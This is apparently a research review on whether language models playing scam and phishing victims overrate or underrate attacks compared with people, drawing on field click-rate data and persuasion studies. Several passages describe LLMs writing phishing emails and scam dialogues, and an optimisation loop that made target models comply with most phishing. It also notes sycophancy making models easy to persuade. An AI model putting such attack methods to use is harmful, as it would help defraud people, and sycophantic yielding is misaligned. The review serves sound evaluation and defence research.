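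The clearest sign of excessive suspicion comes from phone calls. *ScriptMind* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a project to build a scam detector with the Korean police, tested models on real scam calls in which the caller posed as a prosecutor, and on an equal number of conversations in which a genuine police officer issues a summons. Three commercial models caught almost all the scams, but GPT-4o also mistook about 20% of the genuine officers for fraudsters, Gemini 2.0 Flash 58% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 66%. (These percentages are double the published ones, which give false alarms as a share of all calls, including the scams.) These are older models, and the honest calls were unusually hard to tell from the scams. Still, a simulated target that distrusted two out of three genuine officers would be a poor model of the public.

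People can't afford to be so suspicious. In the standard theory of such decisions, a person should treat a message as fraud only if its features are sufficiently more typical of fraud than of honest mail. How much more depends on the base rate and on the cost of each mistake:

required ratio = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of snubbing an honest sender / cost of being defrauded)

Suppose one message in 500 is fraudulent and being defrauded is 50 times as bad as snubbing an honest sender. A sensible person then gets suspicious only when a message is about ten times as typical of fraud as of honest mail. If half of all messages were fraudulent, that threshold would drop to 0.02, and she should distrust nearly everything. A simulated target also loses nothing by snubbing a real courier, which lowers the threshold to zero. Having nothing at stake might make a model careless with $100, but it could equally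 make the model careless about turning away honest callers.

Rarity may also make people worse at noticing fraud. *Hacking The Human* applies to email the "prevalence effect", in which people find rare signals harder to detect, even allowing for how seldom they occur. Not every experiment with phishing emails has found this effect. If it is real, a person who hasn't seen a scam for months is more likely to miss one than she would be in a test full of them.

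Models don't become suspicious in every setting, however. *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* covers twelve studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, playing various personas, judged whether people were lying. In interrogations about cheating, it judged more than three quarters of the interviewees to be lying. In one study it correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a Michigan State University account of the research. When the researchers made lies as rare as they are in ordinary life, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9%. But when people talked about their feelings towards friends, it accepted 71.7% of the statements as true.

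Other tests have found models more trusting than people overall. The models that Markowitz and Hancock tested judged 67% to 99% of statements true, compared with 59% to 64% for people. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) reports that models trained to reason step by step judge fewer statements true than other models do, but still more than people do. Models seem to become suspicious when the setting suggests wrongdoing. A stranger's request for a verification code probably does, but a friendly colleague's request for a file might not.

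### Weak attackers and short conversations

A low success rate can also mean that the attackers were weak. In Yuan and colleagues' study, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 made up a quarter of the attackers but achieved about 60% of the successes. Qwen-Max and ERNIE 4.0 succeeded in about 1% of their dialogues or fewer. When Llama 3.1 attacked in English, three quarters of its dialogues ran out without a result. These weak attackers pull the average success rate down to about 5%, so an evaluator worried about the most capable model should look at the best attackers instead.

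These attackers also didn't learn from their failures across dialogues, as a real fraudster would. Tan and colleagues tested an attacker that does. They had one model write phishing emails under a set of instructions, tried the emails on the target, and had another model revise the instructions. They kept a revision only if the target did worse and the emails still passed a check for realism. On a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (fails completely), Qwen3.7-Plus scored 0.12 with the original instructions and 0.95 with the revised ones. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash resisted the attacks comparatively well. In a further test, four of nine models detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%.

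Most of the original six models were fooled by new phishing emails despite perfect scores on old ones. Simulated targets may be suspicious mainly of familiar scams, and an attacker model that avoids the familiar patterns could make the same target look gullible. The target still wouldn't be realistic, because emails that exploit a model's weaknesses may not fool people. These models were also acting as email assistants, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to a model playing a human victim.

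Conversation length is another limit. Ten turns may be enough for a fake courier scam, but romance fraud often takes weeks. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 46% of participants complied with a request from an AI chat partner after longer contact. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that month-long conversations might go differently, and they tested only one generic victim, without varying age or financial knowledge. Because they also say they aren't estimating real-world success, their 5% can't by itself show that simulated targets are more suspicious than people.

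### People who know that a scam may be coming

People also become warier when researchers tell them what to expect. Besides testing models, Kim and colleagues played 98 participants a staged scam call in which a fake prosecutor delivers 40 scripted lines. The researchers considered it unethical to reproduce a real scam call, so they told participants beforehand that the caller might be a prosecutor or a scammer.

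In the group that received no further warnings, average suspicion was 5.07 in the first stage of the call, when the caller had only introduced the fake case. It fell to 4.13 by the third stage and rose to 5.23 when he asked for financial information, only slightly above where it started. Kim and colleagues attribute the high initial suspicion to the advance notice. That is plausible, but every group received the notice, so they could not measure how much it added.

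Other researchers also have to choose how much to tell participants. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey on personalised phishing, told participants what it was about, so it doesn't treat a stated intention to click as a real click. Heiding and colleagues told their volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails and explained the deception afterwards.

A simulated target whose prompt hints at fraud resembles a participant who has been warned. Its wariness may be realistic for such a person, in which case the evaluator should change the prompt before concluding that the model is too suspicious. The evaluator should also check whether the people in the human baseline knew that a scam might be coming. If they did, the baseline probably understates how often the attack works on people who don't expect one, and an overly suspicious simulated target could match it exactly while still underrating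 the attack on those people.

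## The case that the model and prompt decide the direction of the error

GPT-4o readily paid some con artists, while the victims in Yuan and colleagues' scam simulation rarely gave in. The models, instructions and frauds all differed, so the frauds may not explain the gap. Perhaps no type of attack is consistently overrated or underrated across models and prompts. If the models had been swapped, GPT-4o might have fallen for the fake courier and Claude might have refused to hand over its $100.

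This view makes a prediction. If several models receive the same messages, and the effect of those messages on people is known, some models should give in more often than people and others less often. Changing the prompt alone should also be able to push a model from one group into the other. The most thorough test of this kind uses honest arguments instead of fraud, and comes from Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*

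### Eight models judge the same arguments

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain their reasons and invite others to change their mind. Posters award a delta to a reply that does so. Chen and colleagues took 3,016 replies that had earned a delta without further discussion and paired each with a reply to the same post that had not earned one. They gave the replies one at a time to eight language models and asked each model to play the poster and decide whether the reply had changed its view.

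To measure how well the models matched the posters, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that luck alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so a model that guessed at random or always said yes would agree with the posters half the time. GPT-5.5 did best, with a kappa of 0.178, or agreement on about 59% of replies. GPT-4o-mini did worst, with 0.079, or about 54%.

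These low figures don't prove that the models are unlike people in general. The models knew nothing about the poster beyond the post, and a second person reading the same reply might often have disagreed with the poster too. The direction of the errors is more informative. A false negative is a reply that persuaded the poster but not the model, and a false positive is one that persuaded the model but not the poster. The table gives each as a share of all judgements.

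| Model and role | False negatives | False positives | Replies accepted (calculated) | Bias against the posters' 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 as poster | 30.9% | 13.4% | 32.5% | −17.5 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 as poster | 21.7% | 21.8% | 50.1% | +0.1 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as poster | 8.0% | 37.6% | 79.6% | +29.6 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as observer | 38.2% | 8.6% | 20.4% | −29.6 points |

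GLM-4.7 and Gemini, both playing the poster, were wrong about equally often, but in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues call models like GLM-4.7 resistant and models like Gemini receptive. Of the eight models, three were resistant, four were receptive, and MiniMax's errors balanced out. Knowing the developer doesn't help much to predict the profile. GPT-4o-mini was resistant but GPT-5.5 was receptive, and the larger of two Qwen2.5 models was resistant while the smaller was receptive. An evaluator who replaced an old target with a newer one from the same company could therefore reverse the direction of the bias without changing the attacks.

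MiniMax's average acceptance rate almost exactly matched the posters', but it was wrong about 43.5% of the replies. It also gave the same answer in all three repeated runs only 58.5% of the time, compared with 94.5% for Gemini.

But whether a model looks "resistant" or "receptive" depends on the mix of replies. Chen and colleagues built their sample so that posters had accepted 50% of the replies. GLM-4.7 accepted 38.2% of the replies that had persuaded the poster and 26.8% of those that hadn't, so it barely told them apart. If only one reply in ten had worked on people (a hypothetical figure), GLM-4.7 would have accepted about 28%, and this "resistant" model would have overrated the arguments by 18 points. Even Gemini as observer would have accepted about 18%. A target that can't tell strong attacks from weak ones will overrate the weak ones and may underrate the strong ones. The direction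 of the error therefore depends on how well the attack works on people as well as on the model and the prompt. The simplest form of the third view leaves out the attack's effect on people.

Some of the false positives may also not be errors. Posters sometimes changed their minds only after further exchanges, and Chen and colleagues counted the first reply in such a discussion as a failure. Posters may not have read some of the other replies. The receptive models therefore probably overestimate persuasion somewhat less than the table suggests.

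### The same model in two roles

The last two rows of the table show Gemini's judgments of the same replies under two prompts. In the first, Gemini played the poster and said whether the reply had changed its view. In the second, it played an impartial observer and predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's view. The prompts were otherwise nearly identical, but Gemini answered yes for four in five replies under the first and one in five under the second.

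All eight models became more resistant as observers, and all ended up with more false negatives than false positives. Chen and colleagues suspect sycophancy, since a model playing the poster receives the argument as a message addressed to it, whereas an observer reads someone else's exchange. People usually show the opposite pattern, because they think others are easier to persuade than they are.

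The prompt affects some models more than others. GLM-4.7 gave the same verdict in both roles for 90% of replies, while Gemini did so for only 41%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a prompt's effect on one model will carry over to another.

Evaluators also choose between these roles when they test fraud. They can tell a model that it is an accounts clerk and let it answer a fraudulent email, or describe the clerk and ask whether she would pay. If models react to fraud as they do to arguments, the second design will produce a lower success rate for the fraud, even with the same model, clerk and email.

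### From a debate forum to fraud

Gemini overrated the arguments by 29.6 points, but that figure can't be used to estimate how far it would overrate a phishing email, because persuasion in a public debate forum differs from fraud. The posters had asked for counterarguments, lost nothing by conceding a good one, and may have ended up better informed, whereas a fraud victim loses money by believing a lie. A delta also records a change of opinion, but a fraudster needs the victim to act. And a model that concedes easily on tax policy might still refuse to hand over a verification code, because its developer trained it to recognise scams.

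However, phishing itself provides a small piece of evidence, in the 51 emails that persuaded more than half of Heiding and colleagues' recipients to click. If a simulated recipient clicked on every email it did not find suspicious, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which flagged them all, would have clicked on none, and GPT-4o, which flagged few, would have clicked on about 85%. The human click rate falls between the two, so one model would have underrated the same emails that the other overrated. This assumes that a model playing a recipient acts on the suspicion it would express when asked, and that it clicks whenever it has none, neither of which is certain.

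Prompts have large effects in this field too, as Litvak's tests of email screening showed. But most evaluators of social engineering vary the description of the person the model plays rather than screening instructions.

### Personalities written into the prompt

Many such descriptions use the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Harnessing large language models to simulate realistic human responses to social engineering*, Asfour and Murillo (2023) had GPT-4 respond to phishing emails as people with different Big Five personalities. They found some personalities more susceptible than others and judged the simulations realistic. GPT-4 is long out of date, but later researchers have applied the same method to whole conversations.

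*Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator called SE-VSim. An attacker on LinkedIn poses as a recruiter, a journalist or someone offering research funding, and tries to obtain personal data, financial details or intellectual property. The victim is Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from 2024, with a prompt that sets one of the five traits high or low. Each of the ten resulting personas faced 90 malicious conversations. High agreeableness in the victim was consistently associated with full success for the attacker, and so was high conscientiousness, especially when the attacker offered funding. Disagreeable victims tended not to share their information but were often partly deceived.

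The personas clearly affect the outcome, but part of the effect is circular. The prompt for high agreeableness describes someone "always willing to help others", who often puts other people's needs first, so a model that follows it will help the fake journalist. The result shows that Mixtral can follow a character description, but a real person with a high agreeableness score also has other traits and some experience of strangers who want something.

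To support their findings, Kumarage and colleagues cite research on people that links conscientiousness to obeying authority, but they also cite research that links *low* conscientiousness to falling for phishing. The simulation would have matched some of this research whichever way it came out. Neuroticism has the same problem, since they describe it as making people both more willing to engage and suspicious. Because these expectations fit opposite results, matching them is weak evidence that the simulated victims are realistic. Kumarage and colleagues acknowledge that sycophancy may distort the conversations and that their personas leave out impulsivity, familiarity with technology and stress.

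The average also depends on the choice of personas. In an invented example, an attack succeeds with 60% of agreeable simulated victims, 20% of disagreeable ones and 40% of real people. The simulation then overrates the attack if most of its victims are agreeable, underrates it if most are disagreeable, and matches the real rate if the two groups are equal in size. SE-VSim gives equal weight to ten extreme personalities, whereas most people are near the middle on most traits.

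Even the length of a description might matter. In the forum study, the post served as the model's persona, and the models were less likely to change their minds when the post was longer. This relationship was more than three times as strong for the models as for the people. The models also changed their minds more readily when the post used "I" and "my" often, which made no difference to the posters' own decisions. A longer post usually contains more arguments, so it isn't quite the same as a longer character sketch. Still, an evaluator who adds several paragraphs of background to a pensioner persona may change the success rate for reasons unrelated to how pensioners behave.

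### Success rates that count different things

Some of the disagreement between simulations has nothing to do with the target, because researchers define success differently.

| Simulation | Who plays the victim | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumarage and colleagues (SE-VSim) | Mixtral-8x22B with one strong personality trait | The victim discloses non-public information; trust alone is a partial success | Agreeable and conscientious victims most vulnerable |
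| Badhe (2025), in *ScamAgents* | A scripted bot that is compliant, sceptical or cautious | The attacker model completes four planned steps without refusing or breaking down | 43% to 74%, depending on the scam and the attacker model |
| Tewari and colleagues (PhishSim) | A simulated victim | The victim completes a step outside the chat, such as entering a password on a malicious site | Dialogues for testing a phishing detector |
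| Yuan and colleagues | Eight language models, each playing an ordinary user | The victim agrees in words | 4.1% in Chinese, 5.4% in English |

Badhe's figures are about ten times as high as those of Yuan and colleagues, but they don't measure whether simulated targets overrate scams. The victim was a simple program that gave fixed kinds of answer, not a language model, and the success rate is how often the attacker model got through its script. Averaged over five scams, Llama 3 70B did so in 69% of runs, GPT-4 in 60% and Claude 3.7 in 49%. Badhe attributes Claude's lower score to its tendency to refuse or go off track. The figures also don't fit the stated design, since 20 runs for each scam and model can only produce multiples of 5%, and most of the published percentages are not multiples of 5%.

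In Badhe's study, people served only as judges. Five raters scored 50 of the generated dialogues and 50 transcripts of real scam calls on a five-point scale. They gave the generated ones 3.6 for persuasiveness and the real ones 3.9. These scores are evidence about the quality of the attacker's lines, but none of the raters had to decide whether to give a caller their own details.

The same conversation can count as a success or a failure depending on how a study defines success, even though the target is equally trusting. Suppose a simulated victim believes a fake recruiter and agrees to a call next week but gives nothing away. Kumarage and colleagues would record a partial success. Tewari and colleagues would record no compromise, although they object that other simulators look only at requests for personal information within the chat. For Yuan and colleagues, the dialogue would probably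 end without a result. Badhe might count a full success, because the last of the four steps in the lottery scam is to ask for the fee, whether or not the victim pays it.

Comparing victims within one simulation therefore reveals more about the targets than comparing simulations that use different criteria, which reveals little. The gap between agreeable and disagreeable victims in SE-VSim comes from the prompt, because the model and the scoring stayed the same. The gaps between victims in Yuan and colleagues' study come largely from the models. But without human results for the same conversations, neither study can show which victims are too trusting.

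Expert review doesn't fill this gap either. In *VishBox v2*, Park, Choi and colleagues simulated 571 rounds of voice phishing (phishing by telephone) and report that police experts' evaluation supported the procedure's realism. An experienced officer can tell whether a fake prosecutor goes through the right steps in the right order. It is harder for the officer to judge whether simulated victims give in as often as real ones, because officers mostly meet people who reported a crime.

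### Appeals to emotion

If the model and prompt decided everything, the gap between models and people would not depend on the kind of message. In the forum study, the gap was much the same whether the post made a claim about facts, values or policy, but it did vary with the reply's kind of appeal. Chen and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, label each reply as appealing to reason, emotion, credibility (such as expertise or personal experience) or a combination of these.

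| Appeal | Number of replies (calculated) | Posters persuaded | Models persuaded, as poster | Models persuaded, as observer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | About 60 | 41.7% | 24.3% | 5% to 10% |
| Emotion and credibility | Fewer than 90 | 42.9% | 49.1% | 29% to 35% |
| Reason, emotion and credibility | About 920 | 57.1% | 65.9% | 40% to 42% |

The figures for the models are averages over all eight. Purely emotional replies persuaded the models far less often than they persuaded the posters, although half of the models were receptive overall. There were only about 60 such replies, so the 95% confidence interval for the posters is wide (30% to 54%), but the models' average is below it. In the observer role, the models were even harder to persuade, and emotion alone was still the least effective appeal. The models therefore underrated emotional appeals under both prompts.

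It probably holds for many other models too, but the average doesn't prove this, because eight models that average 24.3% could include one or two that accept more than 41.7%. Gemini, which accepted nearly everything, is the most likely to be one of them.

The evidence that the models overweight credibility is weaker. Replies that combined all three appeals persuaded the models about nine points more often than the posters, a gap that is unlikely to be chance with 920 replies. But some of that gap may reflect the models' general readiness to agree, and as observers the same models fell about 15 points below the posters. The six-point gap for replies that combined emotion and credibility could be chance. Only about a dozen replies used credibility alone, which is too few to judge its effect.

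The simplest reading is that the model and the prompt set a general level of compliance, and the kind of appeal moves the result up or down from there. The general level varies more than the effect of the appeal. GLM-4.7 and Gemini differed by 47 points in the share of replies they accepted, and Gemini's share differed by 59 points between its two roles, whereas purely emotional appeals were 17 points less effective on simulated targets than on people. The third view is therefore right that the type of attack usually can't determine whether simulated targets overrate or underrate it. It would be wrong to say that the type has no effect, though, because a model that is accurate on average would still probably underrate purely emotional appeals.

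Simulated targets plausibly underrate romance scams, but the forum data don't test this directly. An emotional appeal on the forum is an argument that arouses sympathy for some group or cause, while a romance scammer exploits the victim's affection for the scammer. Whether simulated targets overrate a payment order in the chief executive's name depends on the prompt, as the observer results show. Many frauds also combine appeals to emotion and credibility. A fake prosecutor, for example, frightens his victim and claims an office. In the forum data, replies that added credibility to emotion persuaded the models at least as often as they persuaded people. For scams like this, the direction of the error again depends on the model and its prompt.

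## Habit, distraction and personal detail in phishing emails

Most people who receive a phishing email did not ask for it and do not think it over, unlike the people on the debate forum, who had asked for arguments and considered them. They are clearing an inbox between other tasks, and some click before considering whether the message is genuine. A simulated target can hardly make that mistake, because the evaluator gives it one message and asks for a decision. This is the main reason to think that simulated targets underrate mass phishing, which succeeds if only a few of its many recipients are briefly inattentive. But simulated targets also read every email, whereas people leave many unopened, and this difference pushes simulated targets toward overrating mass phishing.

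### Clicking without deciding

Arun Vishwanath and colleagues developed a model of phishing in which suspicion protects the recipient. Recipients may not become suspicious if they read superficially, trusting a familiar logo or reacting to a deadline without examining the rest of the message. They may also act from habit. Someone who opens and answers email all day does it automatically, and may click without forming any opinion of the message.

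A language model can imitate superficial reading because it too can give a logo or a deadline too much weight. Habit is harder to imitate because a person who clicks from habit doesn't judge the email at all. That person might easily have spotted the fraud if asked whether the email was genuine.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) found some signs of this at a large company that sent fake phishing emails to its own staff. Among the employees who fell for an email and saw no explanation afterwards, 6% reported it as suspicious straight away. They could evidently recognise phishing, but did so only after entering a password or enabling a malicious file. The fake website may have alerted some of them, and others may have noticed without reporting it, so 6% is only a rough indication of how many had acted without thinking.

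*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that multitasking and a heavy load on working memory severely impair people's ability to detect phishing, because the demands of the job displace the goal of staying safe. Phones probably add to the problem, since a small screen often hides the sender's full address and a link's destination, and people tend to check their phones while doing something else. The time of day may also matter. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) report in the preprint of their study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, that they sent their emails between 10.30 am and 2 pm, the hours that a book by Vishwanath recommends for getting the most clicks.

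If an evaluator tells a simulated target that it is tired and in a hurry, the model will write like someone in a hurry, but the evaluator still shows it the whole message and asks what it wants to do. A more realistic test would place the email among dozens of others and give the model a different task to finish. Tan and colleagues did something similar when they had models manage an inbox, but those models were acting as assistants, not as people.

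### What employees do with phishing emails

The company in Lain and colleagues' study sent each of 14,733 employees eight simulated phishing emails at random times between July 2019 and October 2020. The emails imitated broad phishing campaigns, with pretexts such as a password check or a parcel delivery. Employees knew the company sometimes ran phishing exercises, but not that this study was under way. The researchers counted clicks and "dangerous actions", which meant entering a password on the fake site or enabling macros (small programs inside a document) in an attachment.

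Hydari and colleagues analysed a similar programme at a large research university, which sent 192,840 emails to 19,341 staff in 17 campaigns between 2016 and early 2020.

| Emails | Clicked | Went on to a dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| Company, all emails | 5.67% | 4.14% |
| Company, emails with a warning above them (calculated) | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Company, emails without a warning (calculated) | 10.1% | 7.6% |
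| University, all emails | 12.47% | 2.99% (passwords only, in campaigns that asked for one) |

The human baseline for mass phishing in this study depends on whether employees saw a warning. The company put one above the emails for two thirds of them, and that group fell for the emails about a third as often as the rest. For a simulated target that sees the email without a warning, the right comparison is therefore the 7.6% rate among employees who saw no warning, not the 4.14% rate across all employees.

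The choice of outcome matters as much. At the university, people clicked about four times as often as they entered a password. At the company, nearly three quarters of clicks led to a dangerous action, but the researchers couldn't detect when someone only opened an attachment, so for those emails they counted a click only if the person enabled macros. They also couldn't tell real passwords from made-up ones, so some of the dangerous actions may have been harmless. Evaluators should not compare a simulated target's statement that it would click with the rate at which people entered their passwords, because clicking alone doesn't give a password away.

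Small rates also add up. If every email had an independent 4.14% chance of catching each employee, eight emails would catch this share of the staff at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.0414)⁸ = 28.7%

The actual share was 25.43% of employees. Even an attack that works on only 4% of simulated targets will probably work on a sizeable part of a company's staff within a year or so if the company receives one such email every few weeks.

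### Why the same people click again

The actual share was below 28.7% because the failures were concentrated among fewer people. Lain and colleagues found that 896 employees performed a dangerous action on two or more emails. If all employees had been equally susceptible and their responses to each email independent, the number would have been about 600. Employees who never saw a warning were more likely to fall for emails repeatedly, and allowing for this raises the expected number to about 730. There were still about 165 more repeat victims than expected, presumably because some people are more susceptible than others.

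The university data show the same clustering. People who had clicked on one phishing email clicked on the next 20.04% of the time, compared with 9.25% for those who hadn't. This gap could reflect habit, with one click making the next more likely, but it could also appear if clicking had no effect on later behavior.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 employees click on 8% of phishing emails, the other 100 click on 40%, and these rates never change (all four figures are invented). In the large group, 72 people click on the first email, and in the small one, 40 do. Of those 112 people, about 22 click on the second email, which is 19%. Of the 888 who didn't click on the first, about 90 click on the second, which is 10%. These rates are close to the ones at the university, although nobody in the example has formed a habit. They differ because susceptible employees make up a larger share of the people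 who clicked the first time.

Hydari and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations statistically. They estimate that clicking on one email and seeing the training page that followed raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, and they conclude that most repeat clicking reflects stable differences between people. The lower estimate fits that conclusion because it is about an eighth of the 10.8-point gap, but the upper estimate is about two thirds of it. Stable differences may also include habit in Vishwanath's sense, because a person who always skims email on a phone has a lasting habit that did not come from any single click.

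Under either explanation, simulated targets can misstate an attack's success rate. In the invented example, the 100 susceptible employees make up a tenth of the staff but account for 40 of the 112 clicks. An evaluator who modelled every simulated target on the typical employee would find a success rate of 8%, when the true rate is 11.2%. Running the same persona a thousand times wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate for the typical employee more precise.

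At the company, the most susceptible employees were people such as shop staff who used a computer all day, but mainly for a single specialised program. They were more susceptible than employees who rarely used a computer. A persona generator that picks occupations and hobbies at random could easily miss this pattern.

### Scams that look for the most gullible

Some fraudsters may want a message that almost nobody believes. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made this argument in 2012 in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* The scam in the title promises the victim a share of a fortune in return for a series of advance payments. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but the fraudster then spends hours writing to each person who replies, and those hours are wasted if that person becomes suspicious before paying. An absurd first message drives away the people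 who would have dropped out later, so most of those who still reply are very gullible.

The table gives an invented example in which each message goes to a million people, each victim pays $2,000, and each reply costs the fraudster $50 in time.

| Opening message | Replies | Victims | Income | Cost of replies | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 1,000 | 20 | $40,000 | $50,000 | −$10,000 |
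| Crude | 50 | 15 | $30,000 | $2,500 | $27,500 |

The crude message gets a twentieth as many replies as the polished one, but only the crude one makes money. An evaluator who tested both on simulated targets with ordinary personas would probably find that the polished message seldom worked and the crude one never did. The simulation would miss all 15 of the crude scam's victims, because these victims are about one person in 67,000 and do not resemble an ordinary persona.

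Herley's argument is theoretical, and it applies only where replies are expensive. A fake login page collects passwords automatically, so a phisher who uses one has little reason to deter anyone. Language models may weaken the argument further, because they can handle the correspondence. If a reply cost $1 instead of $50, the polished message in the example would earn $39,000 and the crude one just under $30,000. Fraudsters who automate their replies therefore have a reason to write more believable messages, and a simulated target with an ordinary persona is better suited to testing those messages.

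### Successes too rare to see

Even a perfectly realistic simulated target would be of little use in a small test of mass phishing. Suppose that an email works on 0.5% of people and an evaluator tries it on 100 simulated targets that behave exactly as people do. The chance of seeing no success at all is

(1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ = 61%

More often than not, the evaluator would report that the attack had failed completely, even though the same email would fool about 50 people if sent to 10,000. With 250 targets, the number of cases Meta used for each attacker in its spear-phishing test, the chance of seeing no successes would still be 29%.

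If an attack fools none of 100 targets, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 300 victims among 10,000 recipients. If the true rate is 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 600 targets for a 95% chance of seeing even one success. To reliably distinguish an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time from one who succeeds 0.5% of the time, the evaluator would need more than 4,000 targets for each.

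Simulated targets are cheap enough for tests of that size, which is one of their advantages over volunteers. But a larger sample helps only if the targets can fail in the ways people do. If a model recognises a parcel scam every time it reads one, the scam's success rate will be zero whether the test has 100 runs or 10,000.

### Why mass phishing might be overrated instead

Hydari and colleagues report that people opened only 35.15% of the emails in the campaigns that tracked opening. Such tracking is imperfect, but clearly many recipients never saw the message. A simulated target reads all of its messages, so even one that judged them exactly as an attentive person would could still overrate an attack. The human success rate can be written as

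success rate = share opened × (a × c₁ + (1 − a) × c₂)

where *a* is the share of opened emails that people handle on autopilot, *c₁* is how often they click on autopilot, and *c₂* is how often they click when paying attention. A realistic but always attentive simulated target measures only *c₂*.

Suppose that people open 35% of the emails, handle a fifth of those out of habit and click on half of that fifth (apart from the 35%, these figures are invented). Suppose also that the simulated target opens every email and clicks as often as an attentive person would. If attentive readers click 2% of the time, people click on about 4% of all the emails, so the simulated target underrates the attack by half. If the email is more convincing and attentive readers click 10% of the time, people click on 6.3%, so the same target overrates it. The target misses the clicks people make out of habit but adds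 clicks on emails people would never open. Which effect is larger depends on how convincing the email is to a careful reader.

Careful reading does not guarantee a low rate either. In *Engineered Persuasion*, 180 working adults in the United States each read up to eight phishing emails in an online survey. They knew that every email was a simulated attack, and they had to say how convincing it was and what they would do. They said they would open the link in 36.9% of cases, about three times the click rate at the university and more than six times the rate at the company. The participants risked nothing by saying they would click, but their task was roughly the same as a simulated target's when an evaluator shows it an email and asks for its response.

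Simulated targets can also be too responsive. In *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?*, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, played a social-media user who receives a link from a stranger and rates how likely they are to click it, from 1 to 10. At the start of the simulation, a typical attack scored about 4.6. In one example, the victim said it didn't know the sender and needed to check their credibility, then gave a rating of 5. An evaluator who treated a 5 as a 50% chance of clicking would estimate a click rate several times as high as any in the field data, though the scale doesn't measure probability.

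Simulated targets also have more room to overrate mass phishing than to underrate it. If an email works on 4% of people, a simulated target can underrate it by at most 4 percentage points but can overrate it by as much as 96. A model that never clicks would be off by 4 points, while one that clicked on 85% of emails, as GPT-4o might have done with those in Heiding and colleagues' study, would be off by about 80. Simulated targets could therefore easily overrate mass phishing on average even if most of them underrated it.

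The claim that simulated targets underrate mass phishing is therefore only partly right. It probably holds for models that reliably recognise common scams, but it fails for models that tend to go along with whatever they read. Where it holds, the error can be serious even though it is small in percentage points, because a simulated rate of zero misses thousands of victims when the attacker sends a million emails.

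### How much personal detail adds

Spear phishing emails contain more detail for an attentive reader to consider. The attacker mentions the recipient's research, project or job, hoping the recipient will take this as proof that the sender is genuine. Field studies consistently show that personalised emails can do much better than generic ones, but estimates of how much of the improvement comes from the personal detail vary widely.

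Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and emails at universities, and randomly divided them into four groups. In the control group, which received a lightly adapted spam email, 12% clicked. Another group received emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using an automated search for information about each recipient, and 54% clicked. When a person could correct the AI-written emails before they were sent, 56% clicked. Each group had only about 25 people, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide: roughly 4% to 30% for the control group and 35% to 72% for the AI-written emails.

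Everyone in the fourth group received the same email, written by human experts, which offered students from any field a place in a research project. Its click rate was also 54%, so an offer that suited the whole group worked as well as one built on each person's own papers and interests. People who received AI-written emails mentioned personal detail as a reason for trust in about 40% of their comments, compared with about 20% in the fourth group, but they didn't click more often. The increase from 12% to 54% may be due more to a relevant, well-written offer than to detailed research on each person.

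*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports a much larger field study from TU Berlin, which targeted 7,741 employees of a German university. For those with information online, small local models searched the web, wrote a profile and composed a personalized email, at a cost of about three cents each. The click rate for these emails was 10.0%, or 10.4% excluding undelivered ones, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by a language model and 4.1% for one written by hand. Both generic rates exclude undelivered emails. Their similarity suggests that older field data on hand-written phishing are still a reasonable baseline for generic emails written by models.

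However, most recipients of the generic emails were people about whom the search had found nothing, so the groups differed in more than the email they received. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people with public profiles. Averaged over three levels of available information, the click rate in this group was about 6.8% for the model's generic email and 4.9% for the hand-written one. Among similar people, therefore, personal detail raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, rather than nearly 3.

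More information didn't help either. People with short or medium-length profiles clicked on 12% to 13% of the personalised emails, while those with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3%, barely more than similar people clicked on generic ones. Czybik and colleagues think that models given a lot of detail diluted it, paraphrasing where they might have used a telling fact. A senior researcher with the same kind of information got a much higher click rate, 24.2% (confidence interval about 17% to 34%), after spending five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each of 100 people.

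| Comparison | Less personal | More personal | Ratio (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues: adapted spam against AI-written email | 12% | 54% | 4.5 |
| Heiding and colleagues: one email for the whole group against AI-written email | 54% | 54% | 1.0 |
| Czybik and colleagues: all generic emails against AI-written email | 3.9% | 10.4% | 2.6 |
| Czybik and colleagues: generic emails to people with profiles against AI-written email | About 5.9% | 10.4% | 1.8 |
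| *Engineered Persuasion*: employer's name only against full work details | 31.9% | 43.0% | 1.3 |

The last row shows what people said they would do, and the other rows show real clicks. The employees in Czybik and colleagues' study received training material and notice of a phishing exercise a week before the first emails, so both of the study's rates are probably lower than they would be among unsuspecting people.

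### Would a simulated reader exaggerate the gain?

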